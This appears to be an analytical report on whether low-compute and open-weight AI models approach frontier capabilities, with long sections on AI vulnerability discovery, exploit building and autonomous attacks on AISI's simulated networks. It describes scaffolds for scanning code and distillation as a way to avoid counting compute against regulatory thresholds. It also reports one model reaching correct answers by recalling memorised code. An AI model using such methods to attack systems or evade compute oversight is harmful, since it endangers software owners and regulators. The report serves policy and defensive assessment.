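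Another of their results complicates the table. If developers trained the same kind of Transformer every year, with ever more compute and no new ideas, their efficiency would appear to rise by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Part of the historical rate may therefore reflect larger training runs rather than new methods. Today's frontier models are already Transformers, so developers can't gain again from switching from LSTMs. The MIRI estimate largely avoids this problem because it uses models from 2023 onwards.

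*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large runs. In the extreme case it considers,

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms do nothing until the developer also gets more compute. But it also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because large runs were what they were working on. If so, developers who cannot buy more chips might find methods suited to smaller ones.

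Better data may help small developers more than large ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models of up to 10^19 FLOP with different combinations of published designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. All the changes together cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. This is less than the product of the two separate factors, so the gains overlap. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for larger models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

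Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues more broadly that data explains most of the measured gains. A small developer can download a well-filtered public dataset, but not the private data that leading companies buy. Ho writes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for their models.

### Distillation

Some models need less training compute only because more compute is used on another model or on running the finished one. In distillation, for example, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". An early example was DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took only 3% as much compute to train.

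The student can learn only what its developer gets the teacher to produce. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests such training could explain why K3 does well on general tests but poorly at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot would have obtained few examples of that skill.

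This is plausible, but it rests on an unproven allegation. GLM-5.3 also did much better at building exploits about a month later, so other developers of open-weight models can evidently somehow gain the skill. Filtering the teacher's answers may delay the spread of a dangerous skill, but it cannot stop a developer from training a model for it directly.

A full account of the compute used to create the student's abilities has to include the teacher's, but an estimate of who could build such a model next year should leave it out, because the teacher already exists and the student's developer pays only for its answers. At Kimi K3's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, a trillion tokens of answers would cost $15 million.

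The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not require developers to count the compute used to train a teacher model. Developers should, however, count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes data they discard, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

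For example, a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, which is 2% of the European threshold. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the tokens and needs a trillion good ones, generating them takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 20% of the threshold. The compute used to train the teacher, which may have been 5 × 10^26 FLOP, doesn't count toward the student model's total.

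Under the guidelines, a developer that builds a model from existing weights should count the compute used to train them, although separate rules apply to companies that modify someone else's model. A developer can avoid counting most of a large model's training compute by copying its answers instead of its weights.

Regulators would also struggle to catch a developer that left synthetic data out of its reported compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check reported training compute or to detect whether a developer has used distillation to stay below a threshold.

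Distillation needs an existing model to imitate, so if the leading companies stopped training larger models, it could bring others up to the existing frontier but would be a poor way to go beyond it. One commenter on the MIRI post therefore thinks that rapid catch-up would be less worrying if distillation explained most of it. This is somewhat reassuring about capabilities that no model has yet, but not about those that today's frontier models already have, because distillation could still spread them.

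### More compute at the time of use

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though at a much higher cost per answer. On that estimate, a reasoning model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match a conventional model trained with 10^26. This brings a low-compute model closer to a fixed level of danger, but not closer to the largest models, because they reason too.

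The user pays this cost again for every task, so it matters to a business that runs a model millions of times but may not matter to someone planning a single very harmful act. An attempt of 100 million tokens, the limit in the government test of Kimi K3, would cost at most about $1,500 at Moonshot's launch prices. The commenter who criticised the MIRI post's method agrees that such sums would hardly matter if today's tasks were catastrophically risky, but thinks models are still far from that point and that cost does matter for the hardest tasks they can usefully do.

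Extra inference compute brings diminishing returns, because accuracy tends to rise by a similar amount each time the number of thinking tokens doubles. Repeated attempts can also help. If each has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%.

But repetition is useful only if little is lost when an attempt fails and the user can recognise a success. Someone testing software on their own computer usually meets both conditions. Someone doing laboratory work may spend weeks on each attempt and be unable to tell which of the model's instructions was wrong. DeepSeek's tests of V4-Flash also suggested that extra compute does little to supply missing knowledge.

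### Fine-tuning and scaffolds

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples or tasks, needs very little compute. Fine-tuning DeepSeek V4-Pro on 10 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula, or 0.03% of the compute used in its pre-training. The main expense for whoever adapts the model is good training material, either expert examples or tasks that a computer can mark automatically.

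How well fine-tuning works also depends on what the model can already do. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes, so a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Millidge argues that this kind of training began to work partly because models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. A developer with a method that uses little compute to teach a dangerous skill may therefore still need a base model that took a lot of compute to train.

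A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up its work and checks the results. Building one takes engineering time, and running it uses more tokens. For example, if a model gets each step of a twenty-step task right 80% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, a scaffold that corrects three-quarters of the mistakes would raise the success rate per step to 95% and the chance of finishing from about 1% to 36%, with no further training.

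Once someone publishes a scaffold, anyone can use it for free. But scaffolds also help stronger models, and they work best when mistakes are easy to detect. If a model cannot do one of the steps at all, dividing up the work differently may not help.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is an exception to the rule that the best model is the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI concluded that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and its release seemed to confirm doubts about whether larger training runs were still worthwhile.

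On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference of about one year's progress at the frontier. If a model's score rises by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural log of its training compute (k = 0.168), OpenAI would have needed about 28 times as much compute to get the same improvement by scaling up GPT-4.5. o1-mini, the smaller of OpenAI's early reasoning models, also scores slightly higher than GPT-4.5, at 2.16.

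Some of this improvement came from longer reasoning, which users pay for. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for either model, and it may have used GPT-4.5 to help make GPT-5. The comparison is therefore good evidence that regulators can misjudge which of two frontier models is more capable if they rely on training compute, but much weaker evidence that a company with a fraction of OpenAI's resources could have built GPT-5.

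### How far cheaper models lag

Epoch AI puts open-weight models about four months behind the frontier on its capability index. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) puts that model about eight months behind.

CAISI ran nine tests covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It kept token budgets and scaffolds comparable, and gave each field equal weight. Like Epoch AI, it placed models on a single scale based on the difficulty of the tasks they solved. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. V4-Pro looked much stronger in DeepSeek's own results, about level with models that were only two months old.

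V4-Pro's weakness was hard to see on public tests. It scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%, and on a largely private test of abstract reasoning, 46% against 79%. CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad.

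The main reason Epoch AI and CAISI disagree is probably their choice of tests. Epoch AI combines its own test results with outside ones, many from public tests that developers can prepare for. CAISI also gives a fifth of the weight to abstract reasoning and another fifth to hacking, and V4-Pro did poorly in both. Four months is a fair estimate of the lag on familiar tests, but eight months better indicates how an open-weight model will handle problems its developer did not prepare it for, which matters more when assessing danger.

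The lag may have shortened since then. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same overall capability as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but AISI estimates a similar lag of four to seven months for hacking.

Models that fit on a consumer graphics card are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that they matched frontier performance within about a year. They are usually small enough to fall below the European compute threshold as well. If developers tune them to public tests as much as they tune larger models, their lag on unfamiliar problems could be considerably longer.

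Converting any of these lags into a saving in training compute requires knowing how much compute the frontier model used. V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. If GPT-5 took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, V4-Pro's lag roughly fits a 6x yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. If GPT-5 took 10^26 FLOP, the fall would have to be about 33x a year.

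## Finding software flaws: small models against Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic published several security flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found in software, and other companies soon gave the same code to much smaller models. This compares the models' ability to find flaws more directly than the smaller models' lag on general tests does.

Finding and exploiting a flaw in a large program takes several stages. An attacker has to search the code for parts worth examining, detect possible flaws in them, separate real flaws from false alarms, and then build an exploit, which is a program or input that uses a flaw to do something the owner never allowed. A defender writes a repair instead of an exploit. A model can do well at one stage and badly at the next, and much of the disagreement about Mythos comes from people treating a result on one stage as a result on all of them.

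### What Anthropic claimed

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest, a 27-year-old error in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an outsider crash machines over the network. A 17-year-old flaw in the related system FreeBSD gave an outsider complete control of a server. Anthropic said it had found thousands of other serious flaws but could describe very few, because software makers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found.

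The bigger jump was in building exploits. In an earlier test on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos specifically for this, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, Mythos is a good example of what defenders of compute thresholds worry about, which is that a model can gain dangerous skills as its general abilities improve.

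Anthropic used a simple scaffold, in which it gave Mythos a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked it to find a flaw, and let it read the code and run experiments. Anthropic assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with those that Claude had rated most likely to contain flaws, and had a final copy check the reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000.

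Anthropic offered the model only to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would misuse them, so defenders needed a head start. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that the model's skill at combining flaws into complete attacks worried them most, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to limit access. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that the company lacked the computing capacity to serve more customers.

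### One function at a time

The best-known challenge came from AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE has since announced that it is joining Cohere, which published one of the main critiques of compute thresholds.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder, describes the test. He took flaws that Anthropic had already published and extracted the function containing each one (a self-contained block of code, often a few dozen lines long). He added some context about what the code did and sent it to a range of small or cheap models. Each model got one call, with no tools and no chance to run the program.

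All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest, gpt-oss-20b, has 3.6 billion active parameters and was trained with roughly a twentieth of the European compute threshold. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder to find because it depends on a subtle arithmetic error. Only gpt-oss-120b recovered the full reasoning, and it also proposed essentially the same repair that OpenBSD had adopted. Kimi K2 recovered most of the reasoning. Qwen3 32B rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but classified the OpenBSD code as safe.

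Fort also used a short Java program that appears to contain a textbook flaw but is harmless, because it discards the user's input without using it. Gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 gave the right answer, while most of the 13 Anthropic models and nearly all the GPT-5.4 models that Fort tried did not. Fort first ran the exercise in May 2025, and Anthropic's newer Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 pass it. The result is weak evidence that small models are generally better at avoiding false alarms, because it comes from a single snippet of a well-known public test that the models may have seen in training.

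Fort acknowledges that some prompts contained hints and that the OpenBSD prompt pointed to the kind of arithmetic involved. He calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) was less careful. It linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model and commented that the model needed more scaffolding but was "just as good".

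### The cost of false alarms

After Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. All 18 answers about the flawed code were right, but 12 of the 18 about the repaired code reported a flaw that was no longer there.

| Model | Repaired FreeBSD code: correct answers | OpenBSD flaw: Fort's grade | Harmless Java program |
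|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 of 3 | C | right |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | A+ | wrong |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | F | right in 3 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | B− | right in 4 of 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | A− | right |
| Codestral 2508 | 1 of 3 | D | wrong |

A model that nearly always answers "flawed" will find every flaw, but it is useless for searching. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them is flawed. A model with perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 67% would produce

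9,999 × 0.67 ≈ 6,700 false alarms

for its one real find. At ten minutes each, checking them would take a person about 1,100 hours. To get down to ten false alarms per find, the rate would have to fall to 0.1%.

The 67% false-alarm rate comes from one function, so the calculation is only illustrative. The rate for ordinary code is probably lower, because the repaired function differs from the flawed one by a single added check, and most code resembles neither. Results also differed between models. Gpt-oss-120b got all three answers right, but three answers are weak evidence, because a model with a false-alarm rate of 63% would get all three right about one time in twenty.

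Mythos seems to have much less trouble with this. Davi Ottenheimer, a critic of Anthropic, reports later figures for Mythos, in which 90.6% of the 1,752 findings that people had checked were real. He points out that this rate covers only a small part of the 23,019 total findings. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

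Epoch AI attributes the low false-alarm rate partly to Mythos' skill at building exploits. A working exploit shows that the flaw is real, so a model that can build one can tell real flaws from false alarms much more easily than a model that can only read code, which has to rely on its own judgement or someone else's.

### Who isolates the code?

Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, objected in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) that Fort had done the hardest part for the models by choosing the function. It argued that making a discovery is far harder than confirming someone else's.

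Semgrep gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked each model to find the vulnerability eight times per file. No model got either flaw completely right. On the OpenBSD file, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the wrong function as vulnerable all eight times. Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function every time but made it the main finding only once. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 came closest, with a partly correct explanation in two of eight attempts.

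Results improved a great deal when Semgrep supplied only the relevant function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of how it worked in all eight attempts, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six. (Semgrep's text and tables disagree about how DeepSeek R1 did here.)

This is strong evidence that isolating the code matters, but it does not show that small models search worse than large ones. Frontier models also failed the whole-file test, and neither of the two models Semgrep describes as open-source is small.

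Fort had already answered the objection in his original article. A good scaffold narrows the search before prompting a model for detailed analysis, and Anthropic's scaffold also directed each copy of Mythos to a particular file. Because a scaffold can isolate the relevant code, a fair test of a small model should include one.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* supports him on this point. Vidoc, which also sells a security product, asked a model to divide a file into chunks and then had separate copies examine each chunk. This way, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, although it had missed the flaw in all eight of Semgrep's attempts. GPT-5.4 missed it in all three, and both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time. But Vidoc used only these two frontier models, so its replication provides no evidence about low-compute ones.

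Dividing up the code does not supply the hints, however, because a scaffold cannot point to the right kind of error when nobody knows what the error is. It can prompt the model to check every function for ten common kinds of error, but that also gives the model ten chances per function to raise a false alarm.

### A cheap model on a whole kernel

In *System Over Model*, Fort then tested a small model without choosing which code it would examine. He built a scanner that goes through a program one file at a time. A model writes a briefing on each file, looks for flaws with the help of worked examples, and reviews each finding several times, searching the rest of the code for relevant text. The scanner never runs the program.

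Fort first tried the scanner on the whole 1,653-line file containing the known FreeBSD flaw. Gpt-oss-120b found the flaw in all three runs, gpt-oss-20b in two and Qwen3 32B in one. On the repaired file, six models wrongly reported the flaw in only one of 18 runs, down from 12 earlier. But Fort counted only reports of that flaw, so the figure excludes any other false alarms. He reports no such test for the harder OpenBSD flaw. The models reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

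He then ran the scanner on the entire kernel, or core, of the FreeBSD operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scanner used GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. After ten hours, hundreds of findings had passed the scanner's own checks. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with the help of coding assistants, and several turned out to be real and previously unknown. A FreeBSD maintainer publicly confirmed one. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* says that maintainers also confirmed and patched a memory flaw that had been in the networking code for 26 years. When Fort gave gpt-oss-20b the file containing that flaw, the model found it in all three runs. Computing for the whole project cost less than $100.

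This answers much of Semgrep's objection, because a cheap model searched a large, well-maintained codebase and found new flaws in it. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-5.4 nano, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is a low-compute model. The final sorting also depended on a person and on coding assistants that may have been much stronger than nano.

*System Over Model, Tested*, by the outside researcher clearbluejar, repeated part of this work with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B, that each fit on a single consumer graphics card. The researcher ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files totaling some 20,000 lines. Each model missed the known flaw in its first full run. In repeated runs on the relevant file, Gemma detected the flaw in all 17 runs, and gpt-oss-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14. A single run can therefore make a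 small model look much better or worse than it is.

Gemma still produced false alarms. In its first run, 29 of its 30 findings were false, and the one real defect was not the flaw the researcher was looking for. At the same rate, a scan of all 7.5 million lines of the kernel would produce almost 11,000 false alarms. That estimate is probably too high, since these files handle data from the network and attract more suspicion than most, and Fort's scan of the whole kernel left only hundreds of findings.

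The researcher, who sells a course on such methods, then added a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw. This stage cut the 30 findings to five and kept the known flaw in all five runs in which the researcher supplied it. The five remaining findings still needed checking by hand, but the added stage required no further training.

Low-compute models have also had some success at searching whole repositories in a more formal test. *VulnGym* (2026) reports results for three open-weight models that could read the code but not run it. DeepSeek V4-Flash did best on the hard cases, with 22.6% on the most lenient of three scores. It has only 13 billion active parameters, so it is almost certainly below the European threshold. The same model scored only 9.7% with a different scaffold. The percentages suggest that there were just 31 hard cases, which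 would make the difference seven finds against three.

AISLE's strongest results in practice are harder to interpret because its full commercial system draws on many models, which have at times included Anthropic's. Fort, in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, counts three FreeBSD security advisories each for AISLE and Anthropic in April 2026, and AISLE used that full system to find its three. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a scaffold that found new flaws with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. This is further evidence that scaffolds matter, but GLM 5.1 is a large model, and judging by its predecessor GLM-5, its training compute was probably not far below the European threshold.

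### From a flaw to an attack

Small models have been least convincing at building exploits. In Fort's first test, he asked them how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and several sketched plausible approaches. None proposed the method Mythos had used to get around the main practical obstacle, and Fort did not turn any of the sketches into a working exploit. He accepts that this stage may depend more on frontier models, though he expects tools would narrow the gap. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* cites an older comparison in which eight open models failed to exploit any of a set of known flaws, while GPT-4 succeeded on most. According to the paper, open models have since narrowed that gap.

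In its review of the public evidence, Epoch AI also finds that Mythos' clearest advantage is in building exploits. Across about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-building, Mythos was around seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos was a large advance in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws rose sharply after its release, but so did spending on finding them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

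Small models can therefore detect some serious flaws in code that a person or scaffold has picked out, although they are unreliable on subtle ones. They can also search large codebases if a scaffold feeds them every file. They are still poor at separating real flaws from false alarms without extra checks, and nobody in these tests had a small model build a working attack of the kind that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. The ability to detect flaws and search codebases is already valuable to defenders. Criminals could use it too if they can write exploits themselves. Otherwise, they would have only a list of suspected flaws, most of them false.

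We still lack a test in which a model trained with a known, small amount of compute searches a whole codebase for unknown flaws, using a good scaffold. Independent reviewers would check every finding, not only the top few dozen, and a frontier model would search the same code on the same budget. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) comes close to this test. Its small reasoning model, unlike Mythos, was trained specifically to detect flaws. Combined with a program-analysis tool, it found 15 zero-days in the current versions of five popular projects.

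## Carrying out whole cyberattacks

A working exploit usually gives an attacker control of one machine. To steal a company's research or shut down its systems, the attacker still has to explore the network, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until they reach their target. Several governments and companies now test whether AI models can do all of this unaided. Most of these tests compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they do not measure the effect of training compute directly. But published figures allow rough estimates of the training compute of two of the open models, and both estimates are below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

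### Single skills and complete attacks

AISI based its July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on two kinds of test of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each on a single skill such as cryptography, breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades these tasks by the expertise a person would need to do them. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years' experience in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

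GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier, both overall and at each of the four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag behind closed models had been six to ten months.

The other test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that evaluators also used to test Kimi K3. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Early steps include scouting the network and breaking into a web application. Later steps include tampering with the system the company uses to build its software and, finally, removing data.

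Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on complete attacks is longer than AISI's headline range.

One likely reason for the longer lag is that a model that gets stuck on one step of a range can't attempt the later steps, whereas failing one narrow task doesn't stop it from attempting the others. TechInformed notes that the later steps also require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. AISI cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the task results because it has far fewer ranges than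 tasks.

How large a difference in ability a lag in months represents depends on how fast models are improving. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task frontier models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead about 2.8 times as long. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. If progress has sped up, the same lag in months now means a larger gap in ability.

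### What a run costs

At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The difference was similar on narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI did not run the open models on their developers' own services, so its actual costs may have differed.

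An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help with tasks V4-Pro can sometimes do, but not with a step it always fails.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up for them. However, its test ranges had no defenders, so the results overestimate how well models would do against defended networks. AISI also warned readers not to extend the results to other fields, so a lag of a few months in hacking is no evidence of a similar lag in biology.

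### Kimi K3 and the leading American models

The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, also published in July, put Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. The two institutes tested exploit-building with ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%.

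These scores understate the practical difference between the models. An attacker usually needs to reach the last stage, which is running any code they choose on the target. The leading models reached it in about half of the tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. In earlier AISI tests reported by Help Net Security, Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 completed three. With only ten runs each, the difference between one success and three could easily be luck, so the average step is a better basis for comparison.

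If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a model that finished one run in ten would succeed at each step about 93% of the time, and a model that finished six in ten would succeed about 98.4% of the time. The steps vary in difficulty, but the calculation suggests that Kimi K3 may not need to improve much to become a dependable attacker on a network like this one.

Kimi K3 finished the range once, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

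### The same base model with more post-training

In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2. The two models share the same base model, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. On ExploitGym, a related test, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks within a six-hour limit, up from 39 for GLM-5.2.

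Those are the developer's own figures, but Anthropic, a competitor, also found an improvement. Kumari reports that on one of its internal tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 complete attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model finished three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that Kimi K3 had been the first open model to finish one. In separate evaluations, GPT-6 Astra finished nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished twelve of twelve, though the scenarios were not identical.

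The lag again seems longer for complete attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US standards institute NIST, which includes CAISI, puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. But Irregular saw a similar progression in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3.

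Tests that use published software may also make models look better than they are. In a separate test, Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on code it remembered from training. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on the standard ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, but memory could account for part of the difference.

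### What the results imply about compute

The table sets the results beside the best public figures for pre-training compute.

| Model | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | ExploitBench | The Last Ones: average step | The Last Ones: complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | — | below Sonnet 4.5 | — |
| GLM-5.2 | about 6.8 × 10^24, judging by GLM-5 | 24.4% | 11 | — |
| GLM-5.3 | same base model as GLM-5.2 | 54.4% (Z.ai's figure) | — | — |
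| Kimi K3 | above 10^25 if trained on more than about 16 trillion tokens | 32.2% | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading American models, July 2026 | no known figure | 76.2% | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |

The pre-training compute of both models in AISI's study was therefore probably below the European threshold, though only just in V4-Pro's case. Kimi K3 may well be above it. All the open models in the table are almost certainly far below the American threshold of 10^26.

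Among these open models, those with more pre-training compute were not reliably better at hacking. V4-Pro's pre-training used about 40% more compute than GLM-5's, yet V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones. GLM-5.3 outscored Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, although Kimi K3 has 2.6 times as many active parameters and probably took more compute to train. This is unsurprising because the models' compute probably differs by only a small factor, and Mertens and colleagues found much larger differences in how efficiently developers use compute.

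The gap between open and closed models is harder to interpret. If the leading American models took about as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the open models matched what those models could do four to seven months earlier with roughly a fiftieth of the compute. But the American developers have not disclosed how much compute they used, and they may also have better data and more engineers. AISI's study cannot separate the effect of these advantages from the effect of compute.

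GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 make a cleaner comparison because they have the same developer and the same base model. A threshold that counted only pre-training would have treated them as identical. The European threshold also counts post-training, and a rough calculation gives the amount that would have taken GLM-5.3 over it. When a model practises tasks, it uses about two operations per active parameter to generate each token and about six more to learn from it. With 40 billion active parameters, that makes 3.2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so getting from 6.8 × 10^24 to 10^25 would take

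3.2 × 10^24 / 3.2 × 10^11 = 10 trillion tokens

of practice. That is more than a third of the 28.5 trillion tokens in GLM-5's pre-training. There is no public figure for how much Z.ai actually used. If it was much less, a model below the European threshold became far better at building exploits within about two months and stayed below the threshold.

### A network without a planted weakness

AISI deliberately built a route through The Last Ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) gave results for Zero Energy, a range with no such route and much stronger security. Zero Energy, which took five months to build, simulates a company that does sensitive research. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the company's network.

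*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. Both Astra models ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

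The range was still an easier target than a well-run company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists among AISI's caveats that no people were watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and the models ran without the safeguards the public versions have. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they could reach internal services that should have been inaccessible.

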